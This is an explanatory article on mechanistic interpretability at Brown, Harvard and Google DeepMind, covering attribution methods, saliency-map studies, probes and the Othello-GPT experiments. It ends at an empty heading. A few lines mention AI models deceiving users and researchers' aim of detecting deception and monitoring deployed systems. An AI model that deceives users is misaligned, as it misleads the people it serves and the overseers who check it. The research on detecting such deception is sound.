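# Mechanistic interpretability research at Brown, Harvard and Google DeepMind: what its practitioners are trying to explain in neural networks

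## What is mechanistic interpretability, and who works on it at Brown, Harvard and Google DeepMind?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The field exists because engineers design a training procedure, which then sets billions of numbers in the network that nobody chose by hand. A company can therefore sell a chatbot that translates Portuguese and writes working code while no one on its staff can explain how it does either.

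Researchers want such explanations for both practical and scientific reasons. An engineer who knew how a network reached its outputs might predict where it would fail, or catch it deceiving a user. A psychologist or linguist might study the network as a second example, next to the human brain, of a system that handles language or images. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that someone understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Groups at Brown University, Harvard University and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) give different weight to these reasons, though several of their members have held posts at two of the three at once.

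### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs x₁ to xₙ by a weight, w₁ to wₙ, sums the products, adds a constant b and passes the total through a fixed function f. Its output is therefore f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without such a function, any stack of neurons could be reduced to a single weighted sum plus a constant. Training sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring the error and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

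A network's weights stay fixed once training stops. Its activations are the numbers, or vectors of numbers, that it computes while processing an input, so they differ from input to input.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Given the prompt "Dr Marsh opened the clinic at eight. By nine, Dr", a competent model will continue with "Marsh". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (for simplicity, each word here counts as one token). For each token the model retrieves a vector, often thousands of numbers long. This vector is the initial value of that position's residual stream, a running total that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

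The additions happen in layers, often dozens, each with attention heads and a block of neurons. An attention head moves information from one position to another. At every position it computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term and the keys like labels. The head multiplies the query at the current position with the key at that position and at each earlier one, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. It then multiplies this average by a matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

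The block of neurons, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. Each MLP neuron computes its activation from the stream using the formula above, then adds its own vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. The stream leaving a layer is therefore the stream that entered it plus what the heads and the MLP added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a large matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Vision transformers run much the same calculation on square patches of an image, usually to produce a label or a numerical description of the image.

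### Reading an activation and changing it

Anyone who has the weights can inspect every number in this calculation, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. Thomas Fel, a vision researcher, says in *A Beautiful Puzzle* (Lang, 2026) that he prefers to call a network a "glass box" rather than the usual "black box": "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet."

Reading an activation means working out what information it holds about the input. A researcher might record the residual stream at the last token of several thousand sentences, only some of which call for a surname next, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activation holds that information, though later components of the model may not use it.

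Intervening addresses that worry more directly. The researcher changes an activation partway through a run and lets the rest of the calculation continue. One common version, activation patching, uses two prompts. The researcher runs "Dr Patel opened the clinic at eight. By nine, Dr", saves one activation from that run, and inserts it at the same place in the run on the "Marsh" prompt. If the model now outputs "Patel", the activation carried the name towards the output. A null result is harder to interpret, since other activations may also have carried the name.

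Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, count a pattern of activity as a representation insofar as an observer can consistently decode the expected content from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. This standard comes from neuroscience, where the intervention is hard to carry out, but in an artificial network it takes only a few lines of code.

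### Four things to explain about one answer

A request to "explain" the clinic example could mean at least four things.

It could mean asking why the model answered "Marsh" here. The explanation would be an attribution, a score for how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output. The earlier "Marsh" would probably score high and "clinic" low. A crude check is to delete each word in turn and see how the probability of the answer changes. Sharkey and colleagues trace a line of research to the question of why a model made a particular decision, a question that became more important as networks grew too large to follow by eye.

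It could also mean asking what information the model holds by the time it reaches the final "Dr". The activations there might encode that a surname should come next, that the passage concerns a medical practice, or that the time is morning. Several of these could be present without affecting the answer.

A mechanistic explanation gives the steps that turn the prompt into the answer. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a model that continues the sequence "ABABA" with "B" using induction heads, a kind of attention head that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. The clinic prompt has the same pattern, with "Dr" for A and "Marsh" for B. In an early layer, a head at the position of "Marsh" copies in information about the previous token, so the stream there carries both "Marsh" and "preceded by Dr". In a later layer, an induction head at the final "Dr" computes a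 query that matches "preceded by Dr". It therefore attends to "Marsh" and copies that token's identity into the stream at the final position, where the output matrix turns it into a high score for "Marsh". The same heads would work for any repeated pair of tokens. Sharkey and colleagues consider this generality the mark of mechanistic work, which looks for how a model "solved this general class of problems". Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model completes the clinic prompt this way. It might instead keep track of people's names and retrieve the only doctor mentioned so far.

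The remaining question is how induction heads form. A network starts training with random weights, so it has no working induction heads at first, and something in the data and the training procedure must produce them. Researchers can look for the cause by saving copies of the model throughout training and running the same tests on each, or by changing the training text and checking whether the heads still form.

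An answer to one of these questions rarely settles another. Deleting the earlier "Marsh" would ruin the prediction whether the model copies tokens or keeps track of people, so the attribution scores might look the same under both mechanisms. Michael Lepori, then a graduate student at Brown, described the same problem in vision in the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Community Spotlight* (2024). A network that detects blue circles could extract colour and shape separately and combine them, or it could go from pixels to "blue circle" in one step. Its behaviour on blue circles would be the same either way. Researchers usually test how the network behaves on red circles or blue squares, and if it fails, they conclude that it cannot combine properties. Lepori thinks compositionality is about how a network structures its representations, so he wrote NeuroSurgeon, a software tool that searches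 a network for one subnetwork that computes shape and another that computes colour.

### The disputed word "mechanistic"

Work on any of these questions may be called "mechanistic", though researchers disagree about how much of it should be. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word, two technical and two cultural.

In its narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. A causal mechanism here is a lawlike function that turns some variables, the causes, into others, the effects, and the explanation has to include the network's intermediate activations. The explanation of induction heads qualifies. Scoring a model's replies to test prompts does not, because it doesn't examine the model's internals, and neither does a probe by itself, because it establishes only a correlation. Some researchers use a stricter definition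 that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone don't meet it, because the explanation would also have to cover how the model identifies a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this stricter definition excludes most early work in the field and that few have adopted it.

In the broad technical sense, mechanistic interpretability is any research that describes a model's internals, whether activations or weights. The term was originally narrower. Chris Olah coined it, and it first appeared in public in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about vision networks. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, small groups of components that carry out a task together, from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's output. Several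 of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. There they described their goal as reverse engineering, like a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program. That description did not specify a method, and almost any kind of inspection came to count as mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in the field now even use gradient-based attribution, the family of methods to which many saliency maps belong.

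The cultural senses classify research by who did it. Academics who study language processing had been opening up neural networks since about 2016, and from 2018 they had a popular workshop, BlackBoxNLP. The people who called their work mechanistic came mostly from outside this group. Many were motivated by fear that advanced AI might threaten human existence, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. In the narrow cultural sense, "mechanistic interpretability" means whatever this second community produces. The boundary could be inconsistent, as when Neel Nanda's 2022 guide to the field classed activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper Nanda credited for the technique. Academics complained in public that the newcomers were reinventing probes and other old tools. Many of these academics later adopted the label, which led to the broad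 cultural sense, covering all interpretability research on AI and especially on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe openly acknowledge the incentives, since students need advisors and funders need people to fund. Both had published in the older community and their history favors it, but their examples of duplicated work are specific and easy to check.

Later definitions of the term disagree. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) restricts the field to explanations that are model-level, ontic (about things that really exist in the network), causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, which excludes concept-based interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues include it as one of the field's two main approaches, so the same probe could be mechanistic under one definition and not under the other. Practitioners of concept-based interpretability start from a human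 concept, such as "surname", and search the network for a component that corresponds to it, whereas reverse engineers start by splitting the network into parts and then ask what each part does.

Only the broad senses of the term cover the research at Brown, Harvard and Google DeepMind, because much of the vision work is attribution and concept-finding, which Olah's original usage and the 2025 definition would both exclude. It seems more useful to ask which of the four explanations a paper offers, and whether the researchers intervened on the network or only read from it.

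### The groups and their aims

At Brown, Ellie Pavlick leads the Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab. She writes in *Ellie Pavlick* that the lab regularly collaborates with cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers. Brown Alumni Magazine (2025) reported that she is also a research scientist at Google DeepMind and the first director of ARIA, a national institute for trustworthy AI assistants that began with a $20 million grant. Much of her work looks for something measurable in loose philosophical terms, such as "meaning", the example given in Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?* (2024). Thomas Serre is a professor of both cognitive and psychological sciences and computer science, according to Brown University's *Thomas Serre*, and has a doctorate in neuroscience. He starts from the brain, and the Serre Lab's *Understanding the neural computations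 supporting visual perception* argues that even a partial account of the visual cortex would open the way to studying language, planning and reasoning.

Harvard's work has two centres, the Insight + Interaction Lab and the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who became known for their work in data visualisation, run the lab. Both also have posts at Google, where they founded the People + AI Research initiative (PAIR). In *About Me*, Wattenberg describes himself as a part-time member of PAIR, which is now part of Google DeepMind. The Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas* gives her title as Principal Scientist at Google. The institute's *2025 Kempner Annual Report* (2026) lists model interpretability among its research programmes in the science of AI, alongside engineering, algorithm design and mathematical theory.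 Its members include the electrical engineer Demba Ba and the psychologist Talia Konkle. According to INSEAD's *Demba Ba*, Ba's interest in the field is tied to his hope that people and AI systems will be able to make things together safely in the physical world. Konkle builds biologically inspired features into vision networks and compares the results with human brain activity and behaviour. Naomi Saphra wrote *Mechanistic?* with Wiegreffe while a research fellow at the Kempner. She left for a faculty post at Boston University in July 2026, according to John's *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian* (2026).

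Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He has supervised about 50 former scholars of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Since mid-2024 he has favoured practical safety problems over full reverse engineering, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. A separate set of researchers there came to the subject from cognitive science and the study of learning, including Andrew Lampinen and Katherine Hermann, who both worked there when they published *Representation biases* in July 2025. Lampinen, whose doctorate is in cognitive psychology, has since left, and *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) lists him at Anthropic.

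| Institution | Group | What it sets out to explain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | LUNAR Lab (Pavlick) | How people and language models each achieve language, concepts and reasoning, and what a comparison can teach | Pavlick |
| Brown | Serre's group | Which computations underlie visual perception | Serre Lab |
| Harvard | Insight + Interaction Lab (Wattenberg, Viégas) | How AI systems work inside, in a form that gives ordinary users more control | Kempner Institute |
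| Harvard | Ba's group, Kempner Institute | How brains and artificial systems represent information, compute and accomplish tasks | INSEAD |
| Harvard | Konkle's group, Kempner Institute | How people make sense of what they see, with neural networks as "model organisms" | Konkle |
| Google DeepMind | Nanda's team | What models are doing internally, so as to detect deception and monitor deployed systems | MATS |
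| Google DeepMind | Lampinen (until his move) and Hermann | How training data, architecture and objectives shape and bias representations | Lampinen |

These aims call for different kinds of explanation. A probe that reliably detects the right information could be enough to monitor a model for deception, even if nobody knew how the model came to deceive. Pavlick told the Carney Institute for Brain Science in December 2024 that she wants to know how language models work and how far their processes resemble human ones. A probe will not answer those questions, because two systems can hold the same information and process it differently.

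The groups overlap more than the table shows. Pavlick, Wattenberg and Viégas each hold two posts, and Lepori worked in Pavlick's and Serre's labs at the same time. Fel took his doctorate under Serre at Brown, spent about two years at the Kempner advised by Konkle, Ba and Wattenberg, and in February 2026 was about to leave for Goodfire, a company that works only on interpretability. His publications, listed in ML Anthology's *Fel, Thomas*, link nearly all of these researchers. He co-wrote a 2024 paper on which visual features networks rely on with Lampinen, Serre and Hermann, and *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a 2026 study of a large vision model, with Lepori, Konkle, Ba and Wattenberg. Nanda and his Google DeepMind colleague Arthur Conmy wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Wattenberg and many others. Credit for a result therefore often belongs to more than one institution,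 and agreement between a Brown paper and a Harvard paper may not be independent support if the same person wrote both.

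## Which parts of an input drive a model's answer?

Deleting words from the clinic prompt one at a time is a crude form of input attribution. More refined methods score each part of the input by using the network's gradients or by masking parts in more elaborate ways. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. Serre's group at Brown has worked on both gradient and masking methods and has tested whether the maps help people.

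### Scores from gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. To make a gradient map, software runs the network once on an image, then works backwards from the score for one label, say "fireboat", to find the gradient at every pixel. Pixels with larger gradients appear brighter on the map.

Gradients are quick to compute, but they only measure the effect of tiny changes. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Google's Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the output, although the output depends only on x.

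A common variant multiplies each gradient by the input value. In a purely linear model, that product is exactly what the input contributes to the output. In other models, the products may not sum to the output. For example, if f = x₁ · x₂ and the input is (2, 3), the output is 6. The gradient for each variable is the value of the other, so it is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The scores are then 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, which sum to 12, twice the output.

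Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, starts from a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in each input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

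Here F is the network and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with baseline (0, 0), the path passes through the points (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so x₁ scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so x₂ scores 3 × 1 = 3. The two scores sum to 6, which equals the network's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for practically any network. In practice the method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input.

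Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the credit differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ at (1, 3), while a rival method from economics gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". They argued from a list of axioms that integrated gradients was the natural choice, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four replacement sets of axioms. The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network recognises a panda by its black patches.

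### Scores from masking

Occlusion, the simplest masking method, covers one region at a time and records how far the score drops. In the example, setting either variable to zero takes the output from 6 to 0, so each scores 6 and the sum is again too high. Occlusion can also miss regions that matter in combination. Covering one eye in a photograph of a face may barely affect the network's answer, while covering the mouth as well makes it wrong.

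Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, handle such combinations with Sobol indices, which engineers use to find out which inputs cause most of the variation in a complicated system's output. The method divides an image into an 11 × 11 grid and draws random masks that dim each of the 121 cells by a different amount. It runs the network on every masked image and divides the variance of the resulting scores among the cells. A cell's first-order index is the share of the variance that it explains alone. Its total index adds every interaction with other cells:

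total index of cell i = E[Var(f | all other cells fixed)] / Var(f)

To estimate the total index of cell i, the software compares pairs of masked images that differ only in that cell. In the multiplication example, with each variable scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1, each variable alone explains 3/7 of the variance and their interaction explains 1/7, so each has a total index of 4/7. Fel and colleagues found that the ear tips in a photograph of a lynx affected the model's answer only when an eye was also visible.

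The Sobol method runs the network 3,936 times for each explanation, but it needs only the outputs, so it works on a model that a company offers over the web. The researchers checked it with a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how quickly the network's confidence falls. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the Sobol method scored 0.121 and integrated gradients 0.123, where lower is better. Integrated gradients did better on the other three networks, so the Sobol method's main advantage is that it does not need access to a model's internals. On film reviews with the language model BERT, occlusion of single words did better than the Sobol method, scoring 0.531 against 0.662. The Sobol method's random masks removed about half the words at a time and often took out the ones that decided the answer.

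### Cleaner maps, and maps of scale

Masking methods often beat gradient methods on such tests, even though gradient methods have access to the whole network. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) trace much of the gap to fine-grained noise in the gradients. In ResNet50, this noise rose sharply at each max-pooling step, where the network keeps only the largest of a few neighbouring activations. An untrained copy showed the same increases, and replacing max-pooling with averaging clearly reduced the noise, so the cause is the architecture rather than anything the network learned.

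Their remedy, FORGrad, filters out the finest detail in the gradient. They measured faithfulness as the score on an insertion test, which adds the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image, minus the score on the deletion test. Filtering raised the faithfulness of plain gradient maps from 0.18 to 0.28 and that of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, from 0.23 to 0.37. The best masking method scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds per hundred images, compared with 48 for filtered SmoothGrad. The researchers chose the amount of filtering to maximise this same faithfulness score, though on different images, and a second measure of fidelity hardly changed. Filtering helped less on vision transformers, which suggests that their gradients have some other problem.

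A heatmap also doesn't show whether the network relied on coarse or fine detail. The same patch of an elephant's ear contains a coarse outline and a fine skin texture, and the network might use either. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto, Fel and colleagues (2024) compute gradients with respect to wavelets, small wave-like patterns that each have a position and a size. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the wavelet version of integrated gradients scored 0.049 on deletion, where lower is better, against 0.113 for the pixel version. The pixel version did better on deletion for audio, scoring 0.047 against 0.260. The researchers also found that networks trained to resist adversarial images, which are slightly altered to fool them, rely more on coarse shapes than ordinary networks do. The method can't be applied to text, which has no wavelet decomposition.

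### Attribution in language models

Integrated gradients on text usually starts from a vector of zeros, because text has no equivalent of a black image. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that this works poorly for large language models. Inputs near the zero baseline are unlike anything in the training data and the gradients there are large, so these meaningless points dominate the average. In one example, the method gave too much credit to early words and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using a model trained to fill in masked words. The baseline is the mask token's vector, which the model learned to treat as missing information. Ordinary chatbots, which predict one token after another, have no such token.

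Language models write long answers in which each new token depends on the earlier ones. A fact in the prompt may influence a line of reasoning, which then influences the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method for tracing influence through these steps. On two sets of questions, the method's scores were more faithful than a simpler baseline's in all 40 comparisons on the larger Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models tested, by 11% on average. The tests altered the input and measured the effect, so they check whether the method finds influential words, not whether a reader learns anything from them.

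### Do the maps help people?

In the best-known Brown experiment, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether people who had seen the maps could predict a classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed results from the 723 who passed screening. Participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, maps from one of six methods. They then predicted its answers on seven new images without maps, and repeated the whole process twice with fresh images. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps of whatever was visually conspicuous, which had nothing to do with the classifier.

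The first task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Some people saw maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the gradients of a network's last layers. By the third round, they correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped. In the second task, which used leaves from two plant families, three methods gave smaller but significant gains. Plain gradient maps were among the best methods on this task, though they had been among the worst on huskies. The third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had got wrong, and none of the six methods helped.

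More faithful maps were no more useful, and if anything slightly less so. Colin and colleagues suspected that the maps failed on foxes because the highlighted regions looked alike in both fox species. A bright patch on the ear doesn't show whether the classifier responds to a pointed tip or a broad base. The maps were less useful when the regions were more similar, but the study had only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could explain the failure.

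Later studies also found mixed results. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which included a comparison without explanations. Of those 47, 55% found some benefit, 70% found no effect in at least one condition, and 30% found harm (many studies reported more than one outcome). The attribution method mattered little compared with the task. Maps can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. In one study, they led medical experts to see disease in normal images.

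Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested the link between faithfulness and usefulness more directly. They built a classifier whose rule they knew, so they could control how correct each map was. They then asked 200 people to predict its decisions on wavy curves. People were right 69% of the time with fully correct maps and 54% with maps that were 70% correct, against 50% for guessing. So correctness can matter, and Colin and colleagues may have missed this effect because their six methods also differed in appearance and complexity. But even with fully correct maps, many people stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could name the feature that the classifier used.

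### Do models rely on the same parts of an image as people?

A faithful map may still surprise its reader if the network uses parts of the image that a person would ignore. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared gradient maps from 84 networks with human maps from an online game, in which people marked the parts of a photograph they thought important for recognising it. They scored each network by how well its maps correlated with the human ones, as a percentage of how well people agreed with one another.

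The best-aligned network reached 38%. Among more accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose, and the most accurate, with 85.8% accuracy, had an alignment score of 22%. People tended to pick faces on animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks used more of the background. Only half of the networks scored higher than a single average map that mostly marked the centre of the picture. These results rely on plain gradient maps, which Muzellec and colleagues later found to be full of speckle, so some of the mismatch may come from the maps rather than the networks.

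The researchers then added a term to the training objective that penalises a network when its gradient maps differ from the human ones. A vision transformer went from 28.7% to 72.6% alignment and also classified images more accurately. The gain in alignment is not very surprising, because training directly rewarded it. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal. The retrained transformer's accuracy rose with the visible portion of the image much as people's did, though its training did not reward this. The study covered only object recognition on ImageNet, and the researchers lacked the resources to retrain the largest models of the time.

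### One map, many calculations

The multiplication example also shows that attribution scores don't determine how a model's output will change when its input changes. Integrated gradients gave 3 and 3 for x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3), and it gives the same scores for 1.5x₁ + x₂, a different function with the same output there. If x₂ drops to zero, the first function returns 0 and the second returns 3, a difference that can't be predicted from the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general version for methods that, like integrated gradients, satisfy completeness and linearity (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). Under such a method, a feature can get the same score in two models even if, near the input, increasing it raises one model's output and lowers the other's.

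Even a better map would show only where the evidence lay, not which property of it the classifier used. If a map highlights the snow behind a husky, the classifier might be responding to whiteness, a smooth texture or the absence of grass. Researchers can try to name the visual concept involved, or attribute the answer to the network's internal parts, which Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) call component attribution in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Either way, they have to look at what the network computes between the pixels and the label.

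## What information do a model's activations hold, and does the model use it?

To find out what a network has computed partway through a run, researchers usually train a probe, the kind of small classifier that could detect an upcoming surname in the clinic example. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version. It takes an activation vector h and computes

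p = σ(w · h + c)

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, c is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the input has the property. Researchers fit w and c to labelled examples without changing the model's own weights. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h extends in that direction. Alain and Bengio found that classes became easier to separate this way at each deeper layer of a network.

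### When the probe does the work

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of revealing what the activations hold. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as singular noun and plural noun. They also built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" as an adjective. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

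A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it did nearly as well on random ones. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on real tags.

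A good score on a control task isn't always due to the probe, because random tags still depend on which word is present, and activations usually hold that information. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite.

Researchers can also design a control to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control,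 with an average margin in AUROC of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random successful activation above a random unsuccessful one.

### Information that the model ignores

Even a perfectly selective probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its output. Suppose the activation at some layer is a pair of numbers (a, b), and the rest of the network outputs a. A probe with weights (0, 1) recovers b exactly, but changing b from 0 to 1,000 doesn't change the output, because no later step uses b.

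Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a general version of this case in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* and expect it to occur in practice. Real activations have thousands of entries, so a linear probe has a good chance of finding some simple fact that the model never uses. They propose conditions for saying that a network has a world model, meaning a simplified state of the world that a simple function can extract from its activations.

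They count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could extract it from the input. For example, counts of which words appear near each other contain a rough map of world geography, so finding such a map inside a language model doesn't prove that the model constructed it. They call a world model emergent if it isn't also present in the output the network was trained to produce, and causal if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the expected way. Their example of a causal model is a 2017 network trained on Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. The neuron was causal but didn't fully explain the output, since it didn't determine every character of the text.

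### The board in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Emergent World Representations*, where Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT received only lists of moves, such as "E3", and never saw a board or the rules. A disc can change colour many times after a player places it, so the list doesn't directly give the colour of any square.

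The researchers trained one model on about 110,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The top prediction of the model trained on synthetic games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained one. Memorisation could not explain the low error rate, because another model, trained on no games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

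They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes on the synthetic model were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the seventh layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

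To find out whether the model used this board, they edited it. They picked one square and a new state for it, measured the probe's error L relative to the altered board, and moved the activation x in the direction that reduced the error:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Unlike ordinary training, this changes the activation and keeps the probe's weights fixed. α sets the size of each step. They repeated the edit at every later layer because those layers also take in unedited information from earlier moves.

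If the model uses the board represented in its activations to predict moves, editing that board should lead it to predict moves that are legal on the edited board. The researchers compared the model's top predictions with the correct list of legal moves and counted both wrong and missing moves as errors. Over 1,000 test positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have memorised moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that the represented board influences its predictions.

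The edits can also produce attribution maps over the board instead of the input. For each square, the researchers changed the model's representation of its state and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the synthetic model, the highlighted squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. The championship model's maps included many other squares, as expected for a model trained on strategic play.

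### "Mine" and "yours"

Less than a year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the conclusion that the model represented the board nonlinearly. A linear probe on the same synthetic model reached 99.6% accuracy when it classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, compared with 75.0% for black and white.

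Linear probes did poorly in 2022 because the researchers had labelled each disc by its colour. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be 1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's. A disc's colour is then t × m, where 1 means black. A linear probe can add t and m but cannot multiply them, so it fails on colour even if the activation holds both numbers exactly. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour because it can multiply them.

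The linear code also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the gradient method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. They also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which is consistent with a code based on whose turn it is.

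The board did not fully explain how the model found legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the full set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, more often towards the end. When few squares are empty, a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model may combine several methods.

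Later work has supported the linear result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a tougher baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The linear "mine" and "theirs" probe reached 99% accuracy and 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the directions for different squares are related. They trained a probe that has one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that combines the two. They could rebuild the separate linear probes from its parameters. A list of directions may therefore describe only part of a more organised representation.

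### How coherent are these world models?

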